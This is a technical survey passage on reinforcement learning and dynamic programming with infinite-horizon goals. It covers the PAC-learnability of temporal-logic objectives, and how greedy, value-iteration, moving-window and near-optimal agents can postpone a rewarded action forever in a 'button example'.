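If the top objective is to do something infinitely often and the second is to maximize a long-run average reward, an optimal policy can exist but require infinite memory. *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an arbiter, a controller that grants access to a shared resource. Its first priority is to grant every request eventually, and its second is to make as few grants as possible, so it gets a reward of 1 for each step without a grant and 0 otherwise.

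Suppose a new request arrives at every step, and one grant answers all the requests so far. An arbiter that makes a grant every k steps has an average reward of 1 - 1/k, which is 0.9 for k = 10 and 0.999 for k = 1,000. A larger k is always better, but an arbiter that never makes a grant fails its first priority, which is to answer every request.

The arbiter can reach an average of 1 by making grants only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It makes 10 grants in the first 1,024 steps and 20 in the first 1,048,576, so its average rises from about 0.990 to about 0.99998 and tends to 1. It still grants every request, but the waits grow without limit.

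No deterministic arbiter with finite memory can do this. If it has m memory states and goes m steps without a grant, it visits some memory state twice. Since the requests are always the same, it will repeat the steps between those visits forever and never make another grant. It must therefore make at least one grant in every m steps, so its average is at most 1 - 1/m.

Bloem and colleagues prove a more general result for finite games that combine a parity goal with a ranked list of long-run averages. Optimal policies can require infinite memory, but for every epsilon above zero, some finite-memory policy is epsilon-optimal. Without the parity goal, the agent needs no memory.

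The long-run average makes an optimal policy possible because infinitely many grants don't lower the average if they are rare enough. With discounting, every grant lowers the total reward. If the discount factor is 0.9, a grant at step t lowers the total by 0.9^(t-1), and delaying every grant by one step cuts the combined loss by 10%. The arbiter can always delay them again, so it has no optimal policy, even with infinite memory.

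### When randomising helps

Main and Randour prove that if every objective has finite expected utility under every policy, then for each randomised policy some deterministic policy is lexicographically at least as good. The argument for a single objective carries over because an average of lists of expected utilities that are all lexicographically below a given list is also below it.

An agent that must keep an objective within a fixed limit may still need to randomise, like the commuter with two requirements to meet. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this to a violation of the independence axiom, which ranked lists satisfy. They also note that the agent's best stationary policy may depend on where it starts.

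When expected utilities can be infinite, sometimes only a randomised policy is optimal for a ranked list of objectives. Main and Randour's example is the two-state problem without discounting. Leaving after n rewards has values (1, n), and never leaving has values (0, ∞), so no deterministic policy is optimal. But the agent can choose its departure time at random so that it is certain to reach B and its expected reward is infinite, as in the version of the button example where pressing at step t is worth t. This policy has values (1, ∞), which no policy can exceed.

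## Learning an eventual goal from experience

In every finite MDP, some policy is optimal for reaching a target, but an agent needs to know the transition probabilities to compute it. In reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know them and has to estimate them by trying actions and observing the results. Any amount of experience fixed in advance may be too little for the agent to find even a near-optimal policy with any confidence.

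An eventual goal is hard to learn from experience because some transitions may be too rare for the agent to have seen. A one-in-a-million transition hardly matters over a hundred steps, but over an endless history it is certain to happen if the agent keeps taking actions that can cause it.

### Temporal formulas and a standard for learners

Much of this research states goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for checking computer systems. An LTL formula combines statements about the current state using "and", "or", "not" and four operators for time:

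- X a: a is true at the next step.
- F a: a is true now or at some later step.
- G a: a is true now and at every later step.
- a U b: b is true at some step, and a is true at every step before that.

"F goal" is an eventuality goal and "G safe" is a safety goal. Operators can also be nested, so "G F a" requires a to be true infinitely often, and "F G up" requires a pendulum to eventually swing up and stay up forever. Formulas are all-or-nothing goals, and in a finite MDP each has an optimal policy with finite memory.

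No learner can be certain of success, because its experience may be unrepresentative. The usual standard is therefore "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses a margin ε and a failure probability δ. After observing N transitions, the learner must produce a policy that is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 - δ. N can depend on the formula, ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. The stricter version also requires N to be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

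*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula meets the stricter standard if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any history determine whether that history satisfies it. "a and X a" is finitary, with H = 2, but "F a" and "G a" are not.

### Two environments that look the same

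The proof that other formulas are not learnable uses a pair of environments. In its simplest form, each has three states, g, h and q. The agent starts in g, wants to reach h, and can never leave h or q once there. In the first environment, action 1 leads to h with probability p, action 2 leads to q with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. In the second, the two actions are swapped.

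Each environment has a simple optimal policy, which is to repeat the right action. This reaches h with probability 1, however small p is, while repeating the wrong action reaches q with probability 1. A learner cannot tell the two environments apart until it has seen an exit from g, and a single exit shows it which action is right.

For any policy, the probabilities of reaching h in the two environments add up to 1. This is because the agent eventually leaves g with probability 1, and the action it takes at that step leads to h in one environment and to q in the other. If ε is below 1/2, no policy can therefore be ε-optimal in both. So a learner that has seen no exit fails at least half the time in one of the environments. The probability of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 - p)^N, so the learner can meet the standard only if

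½(1 - p)^N ≤ δ, which means N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 - p).

For δ = 0.1, this gives the following minimum numbers of samples.

| Probability p of leaving g | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 161 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million |

For any N fixed in advance, a small enough p makes N insufficient. Letting the learner sample any state and action doesn't help, because it still has to wait for an exit from g.

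The same pair of environments works for the safety goal "never reach q". For other formulas, Yang and colleagues replace the three states with chains of states and choose what is true in each. They show that for every formula that isn't finitary, some pattern can repeat any number of times without determining whether the history satisfies the formula. Repeating the pattern forever gives one result, but a suitable change after any number of repetitions gives the other. The agent goes through the pattern while it waits to leave g. After one exit the pattern continues forever, and after the other the change occurs, so satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching h.

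Yang and colleagues also tested 15 learning algorithms, which combined five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning rules. For the three-state problem, they used five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. They ran each algorithm repeatedly at each setting to estimate how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of optimal. For each p, the success rate rose from near 0 to near 1 as the number of samples grew, but the number needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell. A grid problem gave similar results. Only the proof rules out a better algorithm, but the experiments show that existing algorithms already run into the problem at moderate values of p.

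### Learning requires continuity in both directions

A formula is finitary exactly when its 0-1 utility function is continuous. Finitary formulas have continuous utility functions for the same reason "press by step 100" does. Conversely, suppose no single H is enough to decide whether each history satisfies the formula. Then there are histories that remain undecided for longer and longer, and by compactness some of them converge to a history that is never decided. The utility function isn't continuous at that limit.

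Learning a goal requires more than the existence of an optimal policy. In a finite MDP, a safety goal has an optimal policy because its utility can't drop at the limit of a sequence of histories. But its utility can jump up at a limit, which is enough to make safety goals unlearnable by the PAC standard, just as eventuality goals are.

Continuity helps because it makes rare transitions unimportant. Suppose the agent has to reach h within 100 steps and p is one in a million. Even taking the right action at every step succeeds with probability only about 0.0001. Every policy is therefore within 0.0001 of optimal, and the learner doesn't need to know which environment it is in.

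Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, extended the positive half of the result to goals with more than two possible scores. They proved that every continuous objective is learnable from a bounded number of samples. For a given ε, compactness provides an H such that histories that agree for H steps have utilities within ε of each other. The learner replaces each history's utility with that of a standard history that begins with the same H steps, and then solves the resulting finite problem. A policy within ε of optimal for this problem is within 3ε of optimal for the original one. (The paper gives 2ε, but the difference doesn't affect the theorem, since ε can be as small as we like.)

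The learner must also be able to compute H, which it can do if the objective is computable, meaning a program can read a history and print closer and closer approximations to the history's utility. A computable objective is always continuous, because the program has read only finitely many steps when it prints each approximation.

This theorem uses the weaker version of the standard, in which N must be bounded but need not be polynomial. The construction treats every history of up to H steps as a separate state. With 10 combinations of state and action and H = 20, that is more than 10^20 states, so the theorem shows that learning is possible but doesn't offer a practical method. Continuity is not necessary, since Yang and colleagues constructed a learnable objective that doesn't meet their condition, though they know of no objective like it in earlier work.

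### Assuming a smallest probability

The negative result depends on p being arbitrarily small. If the learner knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, then not seeing a transition is evidence that it is impossible. After trying an action 459 times, the learner has at least a 99% chance of having seen any given possible transition.

Early work made a similar assumption about time. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) gave an algorithm whose sample bound depends on a finite time horizon as well as the size of the problem. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) replaced this horizon with a recurrence time T. Under a fixed memoryless policy, an agent in a finite MDP eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves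 and keeps revisiting. T is long enough that, under any deterministic memoryless policy, the agent visits every state in such a group twice within T steps with probability at least 1 - ε.

The algorithm assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough leads to certain success. It computes the best policy under this assumption, follows that policy for T steps from the start, and updates its estimates. This assumption leads it to explore actions that might matter, and it stops when its policy no longer leads to any action it hasn't tried often enough. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in T and the other quantities.

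The learner has to know T or calculate an upper bound on it from the smallest transition probability and the number of states. This bound can be very loose. In the three-state problem with p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, about 230 steps are enough, but the general bound is about 18 million. In one test by Perez and colleagues, on a grid problem with 12 states and T = 19, the algorithm took about 40 minutes and found an optimal policy in every observed run.

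Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, also assume that the smallest transition probability is known, and that the agent can return to its starting state. Their learner first uses this probability to find out which transitions are possible. Once it knows them, satisfying any LTL formula reduces to reaching a good set of states while avoiding a bad one. The learner then works in episodes, each with a deadline so that it can't get stuck in one forever.

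The measure of success is regret, the total over all episodes of the gap between the optimal probability of satisfying the formula and the current policy's probability of satisfying it. After K episodes, the regret is of order √K, so the average gap per episode shrinks roughly as 1/√K. This bounds the learner's losses during learning, which a guarantee about its final policy doesn't do.

### Discounting the formula

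A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can instead change the goal. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023), Alur, Bastani and colleagues attach a discount factor λ below 1 to each operator. "Eventually a" is then worth λ^n if a first becomes true after n steps, and "always a" is worth 1 - λ^n if a first fails after n steps. Late events count for little, so the utility function is continuous, and an optimal policy therefore exists. Alur and colleagues prove that a PAC learner can find a near-optimal policy without knowing the transition probabilities.

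But a near-optimal policy for the discounted formula can be useless for the original. Suppose one action has a one-in-a-million risk of disaster at each step and another has none. With λ = 0.99, repeating the risky action forever has a discounted safety value of about 0.9999, although it leads to disaster with probability 1. The two actions' discounted values are so close that the learner doesn't have to distinguish them to be near-optimal.

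Discounting can also give a contradictory formula a sensible-looking solution. No history can satisfy "always a, and eventually not a". In its discounted form, with a single discount factor λ, keeping a true for n steps and then making it false is worth the smaller of 1 - λ^n and λ^n. The best n is 69 for λ = 0.99 and 693 for λ = 0.999, so the agent needs more memory as the discounting gets weaker. If the operators have different discount factors, an optimal policy may need infinite memory. In 2023 it was not known whether an algorithm could always compute such a policy, even in a known MDP.

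Weak enough discounting can preserve the original goal in a given finite MDP, but how weak it has to be depends on the unknown probabilities. Suppose an agent can take a gamble that reaches its target half the time and otherwise fails for good, or follow a slow route that succeeds with probability 0.001 at each step and never fails permanently. The slow route is certain to succeed eventually, but with a discount factor of 0.99 its discounted value is only about 0.09, compared with 0.495 for the gamble. The agent chooses the slow route only if the factor is above about 0.999, and a slower route would need a factor even closer to 1.

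### Translating the formula into average reward

Long-run average reward doesn't favour early success, so it can represent the original goal exactly, but the reward may have to depend on the past. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A successful car eventually stays away from the station forever, so its average equals the reward for staying away. A car that never visits has the same average, so no reward based only on the current transition can distinguish the two cars.

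The paper proves that a reward with finite memory is always enough. The reward depends on progress on the formula and on which transitions the agent has seen so far. Any policy that maximises the average reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, and any policy within ε of optimal for the reward is within ε of optimal for the formula. The memory can be exponential in the size of the problem.

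To learn such a policy, the agent solves a series of discounted problems. In round k it uses a discount factor of 1 - 1/k, aims for a margin of 1/k, and allows a failure probability of 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round on, every policy the agent produces is optimal. There can't be a bound on when that round comes, because average reward isn't PAC-learnable either.

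That method also relies on repeated attempts at the problem. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, let the agent learn in a single history without resets. This requires mistakes to be reversible, so they assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, or a slightly weaker condition. The three-state problem violates both conditions, since an agent that enters q can never leave. The paper also restricts the goal to formulas φ equivalent to "eventually φ", such as reaching a target or visiting it infinitely often. Safety goals don't qualify, because a single early violation is final. Under these conditions the learner converges to an optimal policy, again without a time limit.

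| Method | Assumptions about the environment | Goal | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | known recurrence time or bound on it | original formula | near-optimal after a bounded number of samples |
| Majumdar and colleagues | known smallest probability, resets | original formula | average gap shrinks roughly as 1/√K |
| Alur and colleagues | no knowledge of probabilities | discounted formula | near-optimal after a bounded number of samples |
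| *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* | no knowledge of probabilities | original formula | optimal in the limit |
| Kazemi and colleagues | mistakes are reversible | original formula, of a restricted kind | optimal in the limit |

### Policy gradients without discounting

Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's action probabilities in small steps toward higher value. They rely on the value changing smoothly with these probabilities. Discounting ensures this, but developers often train large language models without it. In *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, Lee and Ryu (2025) studied when the methods still work without discounting.

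A small change in policy can make value jump. For example, as in Ross's counterexample, an agent can stay in a state at no cost or leave it at a cost of 1. If it leaves with probability x > 0 at each step, it is certain to leave eventually, so its total cost is 1. The cost is 0 only at x = 0. Small changes to x therefore don't reveal that staying is better, because every other policy near the optimal one costs as much as leaving at once.

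Lee and Ryu avoid such jumps by considering only policies that give every action a positive probability. Under any policy, some states are recurrent, meaning an agent starting there is certain to return, and the rest are transient. Value can jump when a state changes from one kind to the other, as the state in the example does at x = 0. If every action has a positive probability, which states are recurrent depends only on which transitions are possible, so it is the same for all these policies. If total gains and losses are also finite under every policy, the expected reward in recurrent states is zero. Value then depends only on the expected number of visits to transient states, which changes continuously with the policy.

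This restriction can exclude the best policy. In the example, every remaining policy has a value of −1, while the optimal policy has a value of 0. Lee and Ryu prove that when no rewards are negative, the remaining policies come arbitrarily close to the optimal value. This result covers an agent whose only reward is for reaching a target. An agent with a safety goal may do much worse than optimal if it keeps every action possible, since it will eventually try the dangerous action.

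Lee and Ryu prove that for one version, the natural policy gradient, the gap to the best value among these policies shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of updates. With suitably growing step sizes, the gap shrinks exponentially. In two small grid problems with non-negative rewards, this version converged to the optimal value. A simpler version, which kept every action's probability above a fixed minimum, fell short of the optimal value but came closer when the minimum was lower. The proofs cover policies that store a separate probability for each action in each state. Lee and Ryu leave for future work neural networks that can represent only some policies.

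When the agent has to estimate values from samples, their bound on the number of samples depends on a half-life. This is the number of steps after which an agent starting in any state has at least an even chance of having left the transient states. In the three-state problem, the half-life is 7 steps for p = 0.1 and 693 for p = 0.001, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0. The method therefore needs more samples when the decisive transition is rarer, and Yang and colleagues proved that this is true of any learner with this goal.

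## How maximising procedures come to wait forever

The learners in the last section had to estimate transition probabilities. Suppose instead that the agent knows everything about the button example and has unlimited computing power. It can then use standard dynamic programming methods, which find an optimal policy in any finite discounted MDP. In the button example these methods calculate the right values, but an agent that acts on them can wait forever and get 0.

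### Greedy actions

An action is greedy if it maximises the sum in the optimality equation. In the button example, waiting is the only greedy action at every step, because it keeps the optimal value V* at 1, while pressing at step t gives only 1 - 1/t. At step 1,000, a greedy agent turns down 0.999 because 1 still seems available.

*Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (2026) defines Bellman's principle of optimality as the property that the optimal policies are exactly the greedy ones. The button example lacks this property, since "always wait" is greedy and no policy is optimal. Weber's *Optimization and Control* gives an older wording, in which the rest of an optimal course of action is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. This version holds for the button example, but only because the example has no optimal course of action to which it could apply.

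### Value iteration

Value iteration calculates V* in rounds. The agent starts with an estimate of 0 for every state. In each round, it replaces each state's estimate with the best available sum of the reward now and the previous estimate for the next state. After one round, the estimate for step t is 1 - 1/t, the payoff for pressing at once. After two rounds it is 1 - 1/(t + 1), and after k rounds it is

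V_k(t) = 1 - 1/(t + k - 1).

These estimates converge uniformly to the correct value of 1. After 100 rounds, none is off by more than 0.01.

Weber proves that value iteration converges to the optimal value, V*, whenever no reward is negative. The estimate after k rounds is the most that the agent can expect to collect in k steps, so it never exceeds V*. Any policy's expected total is the limit of its expected total over k steps as k grows, so the estimates can't converge to less than V*. *A Note on Positive Dynamic Programming* extends the result, for countably many states, to problems in which some rewards are negative but the optimal values are not.

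The problem arises when the agent turns the estimates into a policy. At step t, it compares the value of pressing, 1 - 1/t, with the estimated value of waiting, V_k(t + 1) = 1 - 1/(t + k). Waiting is better however many rounds it has run. In a discounted problem, accurate estimates guarantee a good policy. If every estimate is within ε of V*, acting greedily on them loses at most 2γε/(1 - γ), which is 0.18 for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. But this bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

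The calculation does contain a good plan, since V_k(t) is the value of waiting k - 1 times and then pressing. To follow it, the agent must use a different estimate for each decision, starting with V_(k-1) and working down to V_0. Pressing is the greedy choice at the last decision because V_0 is 0 everywhere. With k = 100, an agent that starts at step 1 presses at step 100 and gets 0.99. It waits forever only if it uses the same estimate at every step.

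### Policy improvement

Policy improvement starts from a policy and calculates its value in every state. In each state, the agent then switches to the action that would be best if it went back to the old policy afterwards.

Suppose the old policy is "always press", which is worth 1 - 1/t at step t. Waiting once and then pressing is worth more, 1 - 1/(t + 1), so the agent switches to waiting at every step. One round of improvement therefore produces "always wait", the worst policy, which is worth 0. In the next round, pressing is worth more than 0 at every step from 2 onwards, so the agent goes back to pressing. It keeps alternating between the two policies.

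Each switch raises the payoff by itself, and so does any finite number of switches. If the agent switches to waiting only at the first n steps, its payoff rises from 0 to 1 - 1/(n + 1). In the usual proof that policy improvement works, the agent follows the new policy for n steps and then returns to the old one, which is at least as good as following the old policy throughout. With discounting, what happens after n steps matters less as n grows, so the payoff approaches the value of the new policy. In the button example, the agent collects its entire payoff after returning to the old policy, and that return comes later as n grows.

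### Two ways to lose value

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage found a general account of such failures in their work on gambling. *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) sets it out for MDPs in which no reward is negative. Suppose V* is finite. After n steps, add what the agent has collected so far to the optimal value of its present state. The expected sum starts at V*(first state). It can fall if the agent takes a bad action, but it can't rise, so it approaches a limit, Λ. This limit is at least the policy's value V(π), because it also counts any value that remains available forever. The total loss therefore has two parts:

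V* - V(π) = (V* - Λ) + (Λ - V(π)).

The first part is value that the agent gives up by taking actions that aren't greedy. A policy is thrifty if this part is zero, which means that the agent takes only greedy actions (with probability 1). The second part is value that the agent keeps within reach but never collects. A policy is equalizing if this part is zero, which means that the expected optimal value of the agent's state goes to zero, so eventually almost nothing is left to collect. A policy is optimal if and only if it is both thrifty and equalizing.

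| Policy in the button example | Value given up | Value never collected | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press at step 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Press with probability 1/100 at each step | 0.047 | 0 | 0.953 |
| Toss a coin once: press at step 10 or never | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Never press | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the button example the two conditions conflict. A thrifty agent can never press, because pressing at step t gives up 1/t, but an equalizing agent has to press with probability 1.

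A greedy agent checks only the first condition. That is enough when rewards are bounded and discounted, because the discounted value still available after n steps shrinks to zero as n grows, whatever the agent does. It can also be enough in undiscounted problems that are certain to end. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) studies an agent that wants to reach a target before it enters a region where it dies out. If it is certain to do one or the other under every policy, an agent that never lowers V* is optimal. In the earlier go-or-wait example, the agent can wait forever and neither succeed nor fail, so this result doesn't apply.

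Dubins and Savage proved the theorem using probabilities that have to add up only over finitely many events at a time. Sudderth's *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (1972) proves it for ordinary probabilities and adds conditions for a policy to be epsilon-optimal. Karatzas and Sudderth's *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2010) compares it with a test that economists use, which also has two parts. The Euler equation requires that the agent can't gain by moving a little consumption from one period to the next. The transversality condition requires, roughly, that the value of whatever remains unconsumed goes to zero. In the cake-eating problem, never eating satisfies the Euler equation because all the slices are equal, at zero, but it violates the transversality condition because the whole cake is always left.

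### Looking one step ahead

A simpler procedure from optimal stopping is the one-step look-ahead rule. The agent stops as soon as stopping now is at least as good as continuing for one more step and then stopping. In the button example, waiting one more step always adds 1/(t(t + 1)), so an agent following this rule never presses.

Weber proves that the rule is optimal under three conditions: the costs of stopping are bounded, each step of waiting costs at least some fixed amount, and once the rule calls for stopping, it does so at every later step. Suppose each wait in the button example costs 0.001. At step 32 the gain from waiting falls to 0.00095, which is less than the cost, so the agent presses, for a net payoff of about 0.938. Any fixed cost would work, however small, because waiting forever would then cost an infinite amount.

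When waiting has no cost, the rule can also lead an agent to stop too early. In one of Weber's examples, a number x goes up or down by 1 at each step with equal probability. Stopping at x costs e^(-x), waiting costs nothing, and the agent has to stop eventually. Waiting one step and then stopping multiplies the expected cost by about 1.54, so an agent following the rule stops at once, at a cost of 1 if x starts at 0. But x is certain to reach 10 at some point, and stopping then costs only about 0.00005. Waiting for a higher number is always better still, so this problem has no optimal policy either. Planning with a deadline doesn't help here, because for every deadline, however distant, the best plan is to stop immediately.

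### Windows that move with the agent

Many agents plan a fixed number of steps ahead. They find the best plan for the next H steps, take its first action, and plan again. In the button example, the best plan at step t is to press at the last of those steps, t + H - 1. If H is at least 2, the agent therefore waits at step t. Each time it plans again, the planned press moves one step later, so the agent never presses.

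Lattimore and Hutter show this for H = 2 in an almost identical example. Their agent always plans to press at the next step, so it never presses and gets nothing. A longer window doesn't help. An agent with H = 100 also gets nothing, even though the reward it expects rises from 0.99 at step 1 to 0.995 at step 101. Value iteration has the same problem, because acting greedily on V_k amounts to replanning with a window of k + 1 steps. An agent with H = 1 does better if it waits at step 1, where pressing and waiting both look worthless. It considers only the present step, so it then presses at step 2 and gets 1/2.

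The payoffs below are undiscounted, so that they can be compared.

| Which future rewards the agent counts | When it presses | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards up to a fixed deadline at step 100 | step 100 | 0.99 |
| The next 2 steps | never | 0 |
| The next 100 steps | never | 0 |
| At step t, all rewards up to step 2t | never | 0 |
| All rewards, with discount factor 0.9 | step 4 | 0.75 |
| All rewards, with weight 1/t² on step t | step 2 | 0.5 |

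A theorem by Lattimore and Hutter explains why the moving windows differ from the rest. At each step, the agent gives some weight to the reward at each later step. It sticks to its plans in every environment if and only if its weights on the remaining steps stay in the same proportions. To see why, suppose an agent must choose between a reward of r at one step and a reward of 1 at a later step. For a given r, its choice depends only on the ratio of the two weights. If that ratio changes as time passes, there is some r for which the agent changes its mind.

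A fixed deadline passes this test because step 100 has weight 1 and step 101 has weight 0 whenever the agent evaluates them. But a moving window fails because the step just outside it has no weight now and will have full weight one step later. If the weights can depend only on how far away a reward is, only geometric discounting passes, as Robert Strotz showed for continuous time in 1955.

A fixed deadline makes the agent press, but someone has to choose the deadline, and a later one would always give a higher payoff. Whoever chooses it must therefore decide how much loss to tolerate, a question that comes up again with near-optimal policies.

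Windows are fairly harmless if the agent also discounts. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss from changing plans by adding up the changes in the weights. For γ = 0.9 and a window of 100 steps, the loss is at most about 0.0005. With the same discount factor, the agent in the button example presses at step 4, which is optimal, even if its window is only two steps. Game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth without discounting. Lattimore and Hutter think these programs rarely run into serious trouble, presumably because few games have rewards like those in the button example.

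### Agents with no last step

Hutter encountered the same difficulty when he defined AIXI. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* he calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model. One way to avoid choosing a horizon is to let the lifetime m go to infinity, so that the agent takes an action that is best for arbitrarily large m. Such an action always exists when there are finitely many actions. But in the button example, waiting is best at step t for every lifetime longer than t, so this agent waits forever.

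In Hutter's example, under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", an agent that works k days in a row can then take k² days off, and only days off give a reward. An agent that lives for 110 days should work for the first 10 and then take 100 off. If it lives for 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and take 10,000 off. Splitting the work into shorter periods is worse, since repeatedly working for 2 days and then taking 4 off makes only two thirds of all days holidays. The initial period of work grows with the lifetime, and an agent with an infinite lifetime works forever and gets a total reward of 0. In an earlier paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter had already concluded that the model fails for infinite lifetimes.

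Unlike the button example, this problem has an optimal policy if we judge policies by their long-run average. The agent can work for 1 day and take 1 off, work for 2 and take 4 off, work for 3 and take 9 off, and so on. After 10 rounds, 87.5% of its days have been holidays, after 100 rounds 98.5%, and the average tends to 1. So an agent that always takes the action that would be best for a very long but finite life can end up waiting forever, even when an optimal policy exists.

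Hutter also considers a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age, which he finds somewhat appealing because people of age k seldom seem to plan for more than about the next k years. He describes two ways to do this, with a window that grows with age or with weights that fall as a power of time. The two lead to different behaviour in the button example, although Hutter suggests that their behaviour is qualitatively the same. An agent that looks ahead from step t to step 2t never presses, while an agent with weight 1/t² on step t presses at step 2. The horizon grows in both cases, but only the second agent keeps the ratio between the weights of any two steps fixed as it ages.

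Hutter writes that the choice of horizon may matter little if the horizon is long enough, or may turn out to be a central problem for planning in general.

### Human procrastination

People also put things off, but the usual explanation is different. According to Lattimore and Hutter, many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, yet prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks. Hyperbolic discounting produces this pattern. If a reward d weeks away has weight 1/(1 + d), then three years ahead the $50 is worth about $0.31 and the $20 about $0.13. When the $20 is due immediately, it is worth $20 and the $50 is worth only $12.50. A person who discounts this way switches to preferring the $20 one week before it is due.

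Present bias, an extra preference for whatever is immediate, can make someone put off a task forever. Suppose a chore takes 10 units of effort, and leaving it undone costs 1 unit a day. A person who counts all future costs at half their size compares 10 for doing it today with 1 + 10/2 = 6 for doing it tomorrow. She leaves it until tomorrow, when she faces the same comparison.

But she does have a best plan, which, judged from the day before, is to do the chore on the first day. She would choose it if she could bind herself to it, but her preferences change when the day arrives. The greedy agent in the button example never changes its preferences. At every step it prefers pressing at step 10 to pressing at step 5, and pressing at step 5 to never pressing. Yet it ends up with one of the worst outcomes by those same preferences.

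The difference affects which remedies could work. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who pours his drink away in the morning because he knows he will be short-sighted in the evening. An agent with a moving window could also commit in advance, because its preferences change too. If it commits at step 1 to the plan it has then, it presses at the end of its first window and, with H = 100, gets 0.99.

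An agent that can predict its own later choices may not need to bind itself. Suppose the agent with H = 100 expects to press at steps 100, 200, 300 and so on, if it hasn't pressed already. At step 99 it waits, because it expects a better press one step later. At step 100 the next press it expects is at step 200, just outside its window, so it presses. Lattimore and Hutter call such a policy an equilibrium between the agent's present and future selves, and prove that one exists under their general assumptions. There can be several equilibria with different payoffs, which they count as a reason to avoid changing weights.

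An agent that counts all future rewards equally still has this problem even if it can bind itself to a plan. It can commit to pressing at step 100 or at step 1,000,000, and either is far better than waiting forever. But no step is the best one to commit to, so if the agent delays committing until it finds the best step, it will never press.

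## Near-optimal policies and the lengthening wait

An agent that can't find a best step to press the button can settle for a good one. Pressing at step t falls short of the optimal value by 1/t, so a plan within a margin ε of optimal has to press after step 1/ε. For a margin of 0.0001, that means pressing after step 10,000.

Randomising doesn't allow a much earlier press. Any press by step n falls at least 1/n short, so an agent that presses by step n with probability P has a total shortfall of at least P/n. An ε-optimal policy must therefore have P below nε. If ε is 0.0001, the agent has less than a 1% chance of pressing in the first 100 steps.

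As the margin shrinks, near-optimal policies therefore converge to never pressing, in the sense that they look more and more like it over any fixed stretch of time. Someone who watches the agent for 100 steps can't tell whether it is following an excellent policy or the worst one, which is never to press.

### Drift

Suppose the agent accepts any plan within 0.01 of optimal. At step 1 it plans to press at step 101. When step 101 comes, it replans and chooses to press at step 102 instead, which is also within 0.01 of optimal. At step 102 it chooses step 103, and so on. Every plan is epsilon-optimal when the agent adopts it, but the agent never presses and gets 0. We can call this drift. It happens because the agent's rule allows it to press at step 101 but doesn't require it to.

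Drift looks like the procrastination of agents whose preferences change over time, but a drifting agent's preferences and margin stay the same throughout. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) demonstrates such procrastination in a simulated agent with hyperbolic discounting. At every step, the agent planned to take a small immediate reward once more and then leave for a better one, but it never left.

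Tightening the margin over time makes things worse. If the margin at step t is 1/(2t), pressing is never good enough, so the agent has to wait at every step and never presses.

Drift can happen even when an optimal policy exists. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent should press at once from step 11 onwards. But delaying one more step always reduces the payoff by slightly less than 0.01, so an agent with a margin of 0.01 may delay at every step. If it does, it loses the whole discounted payoff, which was 0.822 at the start. In a problem with bounded rewards and discount factor γ, an agent that replans at every step with a margin ε loses at most ε/(1 - γ). This bound is 1 for the agent above, so it guarantees nothing, but for a margin of 0.0001 it is 0.01. Without discounting there is no such bound.

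The simplest remedy is to adopt one plan and carry it out. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) calls an agent that does this "pre-committed" and an agent that re-solves the problem at every moment "naive". A pre-committed agent with a margin of 0.01 presses at step 101 and gets 0.990.

But when chance is involved, a plan that is near-optimal at the start can become a bad one. Suppose a light comes on at step 1 with probability 1/200 and has no effect on the button. A plan to press at step 201 if the light stays off, and never to press if it comes on, is worth 199/201, or about 0.99005. This is within 0.01 of optimal, but if the light comes on, an agent that sticks to the plan gets nothing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that optimal policies don't have this problem. A policy that is optimal at the start takes optimal actions after every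 history it can reach.

We can avoid both problems with a fixed policy that is epsilon-optimal after every history, such as "wait through step 100, then press at the first opportunity". An agent following this policy presses at step 101 or, if something prevents that, as soon as it can afterward.

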